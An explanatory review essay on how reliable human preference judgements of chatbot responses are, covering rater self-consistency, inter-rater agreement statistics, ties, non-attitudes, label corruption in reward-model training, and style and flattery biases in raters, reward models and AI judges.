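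However, judging similarity differs from judging preference, because Ruth can decide that two responses contain the same advice without deciding which she would rather receive. The repeats also came as few as 12 items later, when raters might still have remembered their scores. A one-point change is a small disagreement on a similarity scale, but in the memory study it could turn a preference into a tie.

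Choices between gambles are a closer comparison, because people have to state a preference. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites an average consistency of about 75% to 85% for risky choices. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), people changed their choice on just over 29% of repeated pairs of lotteries. Compared with these results, 68% is low but not extraordinary.

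The largest test here concerns moral choices. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covered answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their details shuffled.

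On average, between 6% and 20% of a person's answers differed from their own most common answer, depending on the pair. At a 20% departure rate, two answers from the same person would match about 68% of the time, the same figure as in the memory study. At 6%, they would match about 89% of the time.

People were most likely to repeat their choice when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less likely when the facts were evenly divided. This supports the idea that people repeat close choices less reliably, which the memory study was too small to establish.

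Some of the changes may have been real changes of mind. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants came to rely more on the facts they considered most important. They may have been working out what they cared about, which would make their later choices the better guide, or they may have been tired and taking a shortcut, which would make their earlier choices better. It's impossible to tell which from the choices alone. Ruth might also have a good reason to switch to A next week, for example if she tried B's bedtime routine and it didn't work.

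### Real, constructed and absent preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that some raters are inconsistent because they have no preference to report. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions were often only weakly related from one survey to the next. People with no opinion may still give an answer, called a non-attitude, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

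A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. It contains some information because the considerations are real, but it may change when others come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably use. Economists have a similar dispute. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) notes that some researchers treat conflicts between people's choices and valuations as evidence against stable preferences, but it models the choices themselves as partly random.

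Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in PRISM and found 683 pairs of cases in which the same participant had written nearly identical messages. In 136 of the pairs (19.9%), the scores for the responses differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the participant may have liked one response more.

The researchers then classified the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the message, the response and the model were all the same:

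| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | 25 | One reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view when asked | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the response or misuses the scale | 4 | A response that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
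| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may be unsettled | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where raters construct their preferences as they answer, fixing the task where it confuses people, and training on the rest.

### What the PRISM cases can prove

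The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the classified cases. The researchers classified only cases with conflicting scores, so 57% isn't an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

The classification also depends on what the researchers thought people could plausibly care about. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, so they classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes. But when Smith and colleagues tested BlenderBot, raters' first-turn choices apparently depended on which model said "Hi" or "Hello". Even so, one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 are hard to explain as a fixed opinion.

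Some of the inconsistency may come from PRISM's page, where participants could have scored each response relative to the others on the screen. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some participants may have left it there.

Some identical responses may even have appeared side by side, because from the second turn onwards PRISM showed two responses from the same model. In one example, a participant thanked the model for its advice, and the same reply about investing money scored 100 and 50. This exchange seems unlikely to have happened word for word in two separate conversations. A participant who saw two copies of the same text might have scored them differently because they felt they had to pick a winner. The different scores would then reflect a flaw in the task, and would be weak evidence of whether the person's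 preferences last.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. Both figures could be right if a few people supplied most of the pairs and were more consistent than the rest. Suppose one participant has 80 pairs, 8 of them inconsistent, and two others have 10 pairs each, 6 of them inconsistent. The overall rate is 20%, but the median participant's rate is 60%.

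The two figures more likely differ because they come from different sets of pairs, though the paper doesn't say so. In a later check with the same similarity threshold, the researchers counted 43,933 pairs instead of 683 and found 54.9% of them inconsistent, close to the median participant's rate.

The larger set contains about 31 pairs for each PRISM participant. Participants wrote only about 19 messages each, on deliberately varied subjects, so they are unlikely to have repeated themselves that often. The set may instead consist mostly of different responses to the same message, since PRISM showed up to four at once. In that case, the 56.4% would mainly reflect that participants liked some responses more than others, which PRISM was designed to record.

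The paper's evidence on wording is more persuasive. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, two differently worded requests for instructions on dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, and one person rated them 100 and 0. Random errors would mostly cancel out across 91 raters, so the wording probably affected their judgement. Raters may have been right to score the requests differently, because one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power. For two requests about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3).

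### Whether raters were just inattentive

Carelessness is a simpler explanation for all this, and Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the four measurement artifacts partly to it. But they say inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear cases, though they give no figures. They also point out that inconsistency varies with content and wording. This doesn't rule out carelessness, since people may skim a greeting but read an answer about politics carefully.

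The kidney study is stronger evidence against carelessness as the full explanation. All 404 participants had passed every attention check, and they still changed their answers. Those who took longer were slightly less consistent, the opposite of what we'd expect if rushing caused most of the changes. Some may still have skimmed, but carelessness alone can't easily explain why people switched more often on evenly balanced pairs.

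### The effect on rankings

Random inconsistency makes a ranking less precise without usually changing its order. Suppose 70% of raters favour model X, and everyone chooses their favourite 80% of the time. X wins 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of comparisons. It still comes first, but researchers need nearly three times as many comparisons to detect its lead as they would if raters always chose their favourite.

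In the lottery study, the share of people choosing each option stayed fairly stable even though individuals often switched. Ai and colleagues found similar stability in their advertising study when they repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and compared the results. The reliability of overall preferences was 0.975 with labelled advertisements and 0.966 without labels, where 1 is perfect. Nobody judged a pair twice in that test, so it can't show whether each person's preferences were stable. Adding raters can't correct an error that most of them share, such as a reaction to a particular wording.

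### The effect on reward models

Inconsistent choices could do more harm when training a reward model, because the model learns from individual choices. Wu, whose raters seldom noticed when their choices had been swapped, also tested how wrong labels affect training. Wu took 160,800 pairs of responses from the data that Bai and colleagues released in 2022, reversed the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models on the altered data. The models were then tested on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

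Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average gap between a model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. Wu estimated from the trend across the tests that reversing 16.3% of the labels would halve this gap for a small model called DeBERTa, and that reversing 32.6% would halve it for Gemma-2-2B, which is 23 times larger.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scored the chosen response higher, changed little. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

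The Bradley-Terry formula shows how the gap can shrink so much while the model stays accurate. If 90% of raters prefer B to A, the odds are nine to one and the gap between the scores is 2.2. Reversing 16.3% of the labels reduces B's share to 77% and the gap to 1.2, but B still scores higher, so the model ranks the pair correctly.

The model also put some responses in the wrong order; a smaller gap alone would have been harmless. With only 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa preferred a different response on 11% of test pairs than it did when trained on the original labels. Wu then used the corrupted models to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selections with an uncorrupted model. The benefit of selecting shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. Even at 50%, the corrupted model's own scores rose as it had more responses to choose from, so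 a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen an improvement.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 20% of choices that go against Ruth's preference in the earlier example, because the original labels also came from people and already contained inconsistent choices, as Wu acknowledges. The experiment therefore measures only the damage from errors added to those the raters had already made. Errors may also do less damage to larger reward models, as was the case with Gemma.

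It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu considers this worrying because raters are probably least reliable on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which taught the model the opposite of what raters had preferred. A rater who guesses on close pairs gets only about half of them wrong, so the model learns little from those pairs but doesn't learn the opposite preference.

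## Whether different raters agree

Suppose Ruth chooses B every time she sees the two conversations about sleep, and another rater, Sam, chooses A every time. Each is consistent, but their verdicts cancel out, as they would tend to if both raters chose at random. Counting how often raters agree is a first step towards distinguishing these cases, but it isn't enough on its own.

### Measuring agreement

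Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose Ruth and Sam judge 100 pairs of responses, agree on 63, and each choose response A half the time. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and here it is (63 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.26. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between people who code the raters' justifications.

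Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Ruth and Sam disagree on 37% of pairs. The chance figure is how often two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 would differ, which is 50.3% here. Alpha is therefore 1 − (37 ÷ 50.3) = 0.26, the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful in large studies because it works with any number of raters, even if each judged only some of the pairs. Both measures have versions that treat a small difference, such as "slightly better" against "much better", as less serious than a reversal.

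Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, depends on how researchers label the choices. In the MASCOT study, two raters judged each of 100 pairs of conversations. Both chose MASCOT in 57 pairs, one did in 37, and neither did in 6, so they agreed on 63 pairs. Two people choosing at random, each picking MASCOT 75.5% of the time, would also agree on 63% of pairs (0.755² + 0.245²), so kappa is 0. If the researchers had labelled the choices "left" and "right", with MASCOT on each side half the time, kappa would be 0.26. The raters agreed that MASCOT was usually better, but not about which pairs were exceptions. Their general agreement is enough to rank the systems, but a reward model also has to learn the exceptions.

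Kappa tends to be lower when most answers are the same, as with the rare complaints about format. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), raters judged whether users' messages in multi-turn conversations sounded natural. The majority said yes for 82.1% of the 421 messages, but kappa was only 0.057. Raters' standards also varied widely. One rater called 11.9% of messages natural, while another called all of them natural.

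### How ties change the figure

In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two researchers in language technology ranked four AI-written research proposals on each of ten topics. They used five criteria, such as novelty and clarity, and could give ties. Ma and colleagues took 150 pairwise results from these rankings. The two researchers agreed in 44% of them and picked opposite winners in 10%. In the other 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

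These results support very different headline figures:

| How to count ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Only identical answers count as agreement | 44% |
| A tie against a preference counts as half | 67% |
| Leave out every comparison with a tie | 73% to 81% |
| Only opposite winners count as disagreement | 90% |

The 73% to 81% is a range because the two researchers may have both called a tie in some of the comparisons where their answers matched. One of them called ties in at most 17% of comparisons on any criterion, so they must have picked the same winner in at least 27%.

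The 90% figure overstates agreement because the other researcher called ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and a tie can't contradict the other judge's choice. On clarity, the two never picked opposite winners but gave the same answer only 20% of the time. The study also had only two judges and ten topics, so the 95% confidence interval for the 44% figure is wide, from 30% to 58%.

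How readily a rater calls ties seems to be a lasting habit. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, had professional raters choose the more helpful of two responses in one task and the less harmful in another, with a neutral option in both. Ten raters did both, and those who often chose neutral on one also tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.728). Two raters with the same tastes could therefore disagree often because one needs a bigger difference before naming a winner.

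### Published agreement figures

The usual reference point is the data that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2022. De Langis and colleagues cite 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the raters they hired. When people later judged pairs from the same data, de Langis and colleagues' Prolific raters matched the original choice 59% of the time, and Wu's raters matched it 56%.

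Several later datasets have more than one rater for each item. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed individual verdicts from two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had three PhD students compare responses in Chinese. A study by He and colleagues used conversations of three to five turns and asked which of two possible next responses was better. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) also used multi-turn conversations, with chatbots that make recommendations, but collected ratings instead of preferences.

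| Data | Task | Raters | Ties | Year | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Compare two responses | Researchers against hired raters | None in the released data | 2022 | 63% |
| MultiPref | Compare two responses | 4 per pair | Allowed | 2024 | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Score two responses from 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 per pair | Equal scores | 2024 | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
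| Jin and colleagues | Compare two responses in Chinese | 3 PhD students | Allowed | 2025 | 76.7% to 80.0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Compare two responses | 3 per pair, from Prolific | Not allowed | 2025 | Alpha 0.25 (about 63% raw) |
| Community Alignment | Choose the best of four | At least 10 on each of 2,582 prompts | Not allowed | 2025 | Researchers can calculate it from the released data |
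| CoVal follow-up | Rank three responses | 982 people, up to 20 prompts each | Left out | 2026 | Shown on a chart, with no number in the text |
| He and colleagues | Compare two next responses | 3 professionals per item | Allowed | 2026 | At most about 60% (harmlessness) and 53% (helpfulness) |
| *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* | Rate conversations on several qualities | Usually 3 per item | Not applicable | 2026 | Average alpha 0.436 |

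The figures for He and colleagues are calculated from how often a rater disagreed with the majority, which was 20.2% of the time on harmlessness and 23.3% on helpfulness. With three raters, only one can disagree with a majority, so about 61% of harmlessness items and 70% of helpfulness items must have split two to one. Even if all three raters agreed on every other item, a pair of raters would agree only about 60% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness.

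The rate at which two CoVal raters agree must be at least about 52%. Hitzig and colleagues could predict individual choices a little over 60% of the time, which is possible only if an average of at least 60% of raters preferred the more popular response. Two raters drawn from a 60–40 split agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Raw agreement in Community Alignment will be lower than in a two-way choice, partly because raters choose among four responses. If all four are equally popular, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.26 corresponds to only 44.5% raw agreement. Comparing that with Anthropic's 63% would wrongly suggest that Community Alignment's raters were less reliable.

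HUMAINE and most of PRISM can't provide a comparable figure, because each rater held a different conversation.

Jin and colleagues report the highest raw agreement, above the 60% to 75% they describe as common in earlier work. Their students shared an academic background, but the responses they compared may matter more. These responses answered questions based on university subjects and came from 65 models, from very small to very large. It is easy to choose between a wrong answer from a tiny model and a good one from GPT-4. Agreement therefore depends partly on how difficult the pairs are, and a study that deliberately matches models of similar quality should expect lower agreement.

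### Why self-agreement matters

If two raters are equally consistent and their mistakes are independent, they can't be expected to agree with each other more often than each agrees with themselves. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters agreed with themselves 68% of the time, which is consistent with them choosing the response they prefer 80% of the time. Two such raters would agree with each other 68% of the time if they prefer the same response. If they prefer different responses, they would agree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, because one of them sometimes chooses against their preference.

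Suppose we observe that Ruth and Sam agree on 63% of comparisons. How often they really favour the same response depends on how consistent they are:

| How often each rater repeats a choice | How often the two share a favourite |
|---|---|
| 63% | 100% |
| 68% | 86% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 100% | 63% |

The 63% agreement could therefore come from raters who share the same tastes but are careless or unsure, or from consistent raters whose preferences differ in more than a third of cases. A developer could reasonably average the verdicts of the first group, but averaging those of the second would lose information about how their preferences differ.

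The 86% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for real raters. The 68% comes from ten people judging answers to their own questions, while the 63% comes from different people judging different responses. Researchers need to measure both agreement between raters and each rater's consistency on repeated comparisons, using the same raters and pairs. He and colleagues had three raters per item but acknowledge that they lacked a delayed repeat test. The memory study repeated comparisons but had only one rater per pair, since each person judged answers based on their own memories.

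### Four sources of disagreement

Two raters might disagree because one is careless, the responses are almost equally good, the raters understand "better" differently, or they have different values. Researchers can separate these explanations by showing the same pairs of responses to several people more than once and varying the question.

| Source | What researchers would see | Design that identifies it |
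|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One rater changes answers even on pairs that others find easy | Repeats that include easy pairs |
| A close call | Most raters change their answers on the same pair | Repeats with several raters per pair |
| Different readings of "better" | Answers are stable, but raters agree more when the question is more precise | The same pair with a vague and a precise question |
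| Different values | Answers are stable, and raters still disagree when the question is precise | Repeats, a precise question, and information about raters' backgrounds and other choices |

Raters may disagree because they interpret "better" differently or because they have different values. For example, Sam may prefer response A because he thinks "better" means more informative, while Ruth prefers B because she thinks it means more relevant to her life. If the researchers ask which response would be more useful to a bus driver on late shifts, Sam may switch to B. If he still prefers A because he dislikes chatbots asking personal questions, he and Ruth probably have different values.

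Researchers can't tell whether raters agree from background information alone. To interpret the age differences in HUMAINE, for instance, they would need to show older and younger people the same pairs of responses.

*Diverging Preferences* looked for sources of disagreement between raters in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's as divided, excluding those where no rater had more than a slight preference. They then examined 50 divided pairs from each dataset and noted possible causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common, noted in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting was noted in 20% and 32% of pairs, an ambiguous request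 in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

Researchers who studied disagreement in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets concluded that most of it comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the raters why they had disagreed or testing whether they would choose the same way again. A 356-word answer and a 53-word answer differ in length, for example, but that doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. Three members of the team labelled the causes independently, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

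The number of divided pairs is also weak evidence of different tastes. If four raters all favour the same response but each choose the other one by mistake 10% of the time, they will be divided on 34% of pairs. If each makes a mistake 20% of the time, they will be divided on 59%. The 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite responses are better evidence, because a close call is unlikely to produce opposite strong preferences, although a misreading could.

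He and colleagues tested more directly whether a rater's past judgements help predict that person's later ones. They asked language models to predict a rater's choices from a few examples of either that rater's other choices or someone else's. On helpfulness, predictions were right 51.5% of the time with the rater's own examples and 47.1% with someone else's. On harmlessness, the figures were 47.7% and 45.0%. Purely random disagreement would not produce this advantage, so some of the disagreement must be specific to the person.

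However, the advantage could come largely from raters' habits in using the neutral option. Always predicting each rater's most common answer, without reading the responses, did about as well as the language models. The results therefore show that raters differ in lasting ways, but not that they have different values.

### Re-reading and indecision

Reading behaviour can provide clues about a disagreement without a second session. De Langis and colleagues tracked which parts of the blurred text their 300 Prolific raters uncovered, and in what order. In 54% of trials, raters re-read something. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25.4%. When they re-read anything, the chosen response was the last thing they returned to 74% of the time, perhaps as a final check.

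Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other (*p* = 0.001), and going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed (*p* = 0.002). This makes sense if raters usually return to a response once to confirm a decision but switch repeatedly when they can't decide. Raters who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.

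These differences fit the idea that close calls cause some disagreement. There is less evidence that carelessness does, because raters who disagreed had uncovered almost the same share of the words as those who agreed (57% and 58%). But de Langis and colleagues had already removed trials in which people read less than 10% of the text, and someone can uncover words without thinking about them. The study also doesn't show that making people re-read would increase agreement, because careful people may both re-read more and agree more.

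After each choice, raters selected a reason: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. The relationship between these reasons and agreement narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.055). De Langis and colleagues describe this as a test of whether raters who share a reason agree more. But the test has four degrees of freedom, which fits a comparison of agreement rates across the five reasons. Comparing pairs of raters who gave the same reason with pairs who gave different reasons would have only one. The result is therefore weak evidence that agreement varies with the reason chosen, and it does not show whether raters who share a reason agree more.

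### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

The best argument for averaging is that it removes mistakes that no individual rater can avoid. If five raters share a favourite and each chooses it 80% of the time, the majority will choose it 94% of the time. Jin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. GPT-4's choices matched each of the three students' choices at least as often as the students' choices matched one another, as we would expect if each student occasionally departed from a shared view and GPT-4 did so less often. In that case, keeping every student's mistakes would make the shared view harder to learn.

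Averaging doesn't work in the same way when people want different things. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, give the example of someone telling a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a response that affirms their faith, others a secular one. If the split is 60–40, recruiting more raters makes it more certain which response the majority prefers but does nothing for the other 40%. *Diverging Preferences* found this problem in ordinary reward models, which favoured one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's verdict instead of the majority's.

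Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response. It was better at telling pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that collecting diverse preferences isn't enough if developers still end up training towards one of several acceptable answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) goes further and argues that developers should preserve human variation as an end in itself (the meaning of "Selbstzweck"), but acknowledges that real variation remains difficult to tell from error.

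Raters can be inconsistent with themselves, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep all disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who scored a correct factual explanation 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. Treating those scores as two perspectives would preserve a difference of opinion that may not exist. Stable disagreement about religious comfort deserves different treatment, and the most direct way to distinguish it from inconsistency is to have raters score the same responses again.

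Researchers who haven't run those tests can still publish every rater's verdict, since others can't recover individual verdicts from an average. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement and included only combined verdicts for the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues could study the disagreement only because the dataset's creators helped them release the individual verdicts.

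## What preference judgements measure, and what they miss

Suppose Ruth would choose model B's sleep advice again next week, and most other raters agree with her. Her verdict is then reliable, but researchers could still draw the wrong conclusion from it. They might use it to support any of these claims, each of which needs its own test:

| Claim about B | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Ruth likes its advice more | Ask her |
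| Its advice is more accurate | Have a sleep specialist check both responses |
| Its advice is better, not just better presented | Rewrite both responses in the same style and ask again |
| It would also win with other people and tasks | Repeat the comparison with them |
| It would help her sleep | Give people one model or the other and measure their sleep weeks later |

Ruth's verdict settles the first claim. For the others, it is at best a clue.

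### Whether raters notice errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes raters miss mistakes. They gave five models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, then asked Prolific raters to mark factual errors in the responses, using Wikipedia or Google to check facts. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves. The table excludes responses in which the model refused the request.

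| How the model was told to write | Raters marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| With authority | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked the fewest errors in the responses where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures come from only 50 to 60 responses per row, so they don't show that confident responses contained more errors. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be due to chance. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing.

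In a related experiment, raters agreed fairly well about which responses contained factual errors (0.64 on a scale corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because raters can all miss the same mistake.

Factual errors had little effect on quality scores, even when other raters noticed them. Hosking and colleagues asked one group to mark ten kinds of error and a separate group to score overall quality. Refusals lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Responses that sounded more assertive also scored higher (a correlation of 0.68), although good responses may sound more confident.

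Asking separately about accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem, because a rater who dislikes a response for one reason may mark it down for others too. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true.

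In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), which Petrova and colleagues cite, Junlong Li and colleagues found that people were less sensitive to errors than advanced AI models were, and favoured responses that agreed with their own stance.

Those models were much weaker than today's. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study of when people trust AI answers, used 12 wrong answers that came with explanations. Only three contained a contradiction. In one, the model answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A careful reader could catch that with simple arithmetic. To catch the other nine errors, a reader would have needed to know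 the answer already or look it up.

Researchers could ask raters to look for errors before they choose. In Hosking and colleagues' data, raters who had just checked for errors gave quality scores that reflected those errors more closely. Checking first makes accuracy count for more in the raters' choice, but only for the mistakes they find.

Researchers can also recruit experts. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how accurately different groups could tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with a background in the subject scored 80.8%, even though English was their second language. The paper suggests that Prolific's "English language" category didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. These results show that a profile filter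 can fail to find expertise, so researchers who need it should test for it. They don't show whether experts and crowd raters prefer different chatbots, because this was a labelling task with correct answers.

### Changing the style but not the substance

Raters often choose responses with headings and lists, but those responses may also contain better information. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the presentation while keeping the content the same.

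In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite its answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, and then rewrite that version to reduce the feature. Raters compared the two rewrites, so neither version had the advantage of being an untouched original. For each of four features, three Prolific raters judged each of 100 pairs, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. The researchers then gave the same pairs to four reward models.

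| Feature exaggerated | People chose the exaggerated version | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Lists and structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |

The percentages leave out pairs without a clear majority. For length, 33.7% is 30 of 89 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten points. Clearly, then, people disliked padding and jargon when nothing else improved, and they liked lists.

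The task may have made raters more critical than ordinary users. The researchers told them to pay close attention to content and formatting, and warned that they wouldn't accept submissions without detailed justifications. Someone who has to explain a choice may be quicker to notice when a longer response adds nothing. The raters also judged single responses to other people's questions, so the results may not hold for a conversation like Ruth's.

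Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a fifth feature, vagueness, but judged those pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. That part of the study therefore does not show whether crowd raters are misled by vague answers.

### Why people seem to like both longer and shorter responses

The dislike of padding seems to conflict with evidence from PRISM. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 of PRISM's opening-turn responses, comparing responses to the same message and adjusting for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the page. A response that was longer by one standard deviation scored 5.56 points higher out of 100, the strongest association among the 12 features measured. Scores were also 3.69 points higher for similarity to the user's message and 1.93 points higher for lists and headings, but 2.14 points lower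 for refusals and disclaimers.

The two results are compatible if raters like extra information but dislike extra words. PRISM's models had to be brief, and the median response was 57 words. At that length, another sentence usually adds information. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make a response longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were mostly padding. A researcher who treats every preference for longer responses as a bias would therefore misjudge many of the preferences in PRISM.

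Chen and colleagues also found that participants rated longer responses as more factual. Participants may have been responding to the extra information, because they used a single slider to rate whether a response was "factual and informative", and a longer response can be more informative without being more accurate.

The researchers tried to measure information directly by counting numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, but this density had almost no relationship with perceived factuality. However, a response can be informative without containing many names or figures, and the longer of two responses with the same density contains more information in total.

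The analysis can't show that length itself raised the scores, because longer responses may have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure. When participants compared two responses from the same model in later turns, the association with length fell to 1.84 points.

### Biases that reward models add

The reward models in the experiment were trained on human choices but favoured padding and jargon much more than the Prolific raters did. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Technical terms may accompany real expertise in ordinary responses, so people can prefer the expert answer without liking its vocabulary. A reward model that doesn't separate the two may learn to reward the vocabulary.

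The people who made the original choices may also have had different tastes from the Prolific raters, which would make the reward models look more distorted than they are. Giving both groups the same pairs would show whether their tastes differ.

Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement. People and reward models chose the flattering version about equally often, but they disagreed on about 41% of the pairs. A developer who checked only these rates would think the reward models had learned people's attitude to flattery.

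Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced some of these biases by training reward models on extra examples in which the losing response had the exaggerated feature. The models then chose longer responses 15 points less often and responses with jargon 26 points less often, while their scores on a standard test barely changed. They disagreed with people about lists and flattery four or five points more often, which is well within the margin of error.

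AI judges are also biased. In the same study, they chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. On an academic forum, people tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal ones. Forum users aren't recruited raters, and they may have voted for a comment because it was funny or because they agreed with it. Still, replacing raters with an AI judge to avoid human biases could easily introduce stronger ones.

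### Why two rankings can disagree

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE but, according to Petrova and colleagues, only 13th on HELM, a collection of standardised tests. They present this as evidence of a gap between technical accuracy and what people prefer. Both rankings are snapshots that include older models, and the positions are directly comparable only if both rankings contain the same models.

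Even a real gap between two measures doesn't show that either is wrong. Suppose models X and Y both respond in the same 100 everyday conversations. When both answers are correct, raters prefer X 60% of the time because it writes more clearly. When only one answer is correct, raters always choose it.

| Result | Conversations | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 95 | 57 | 38 |
| Only X correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
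| Only Y correct | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 42 |

Y gives 99 correct answers and X gives 96, so Y should rank first in a test of accuracy. Raters still prefer X by 58 to 42, even though none of them chose a wrong answer over a right one.

Now suppose that raters never notice errors and prefer X 60% of the time in every conversation. Researchers would need thousands of comparisons to tell this 60 to 40 result from the first one, even though one group of raters caught every error and the other caught none. A preference ranking therefore can't show how well raters detect mistakes when mistakes are rare. To find out, researchers have to check the answers or plant errors in them.

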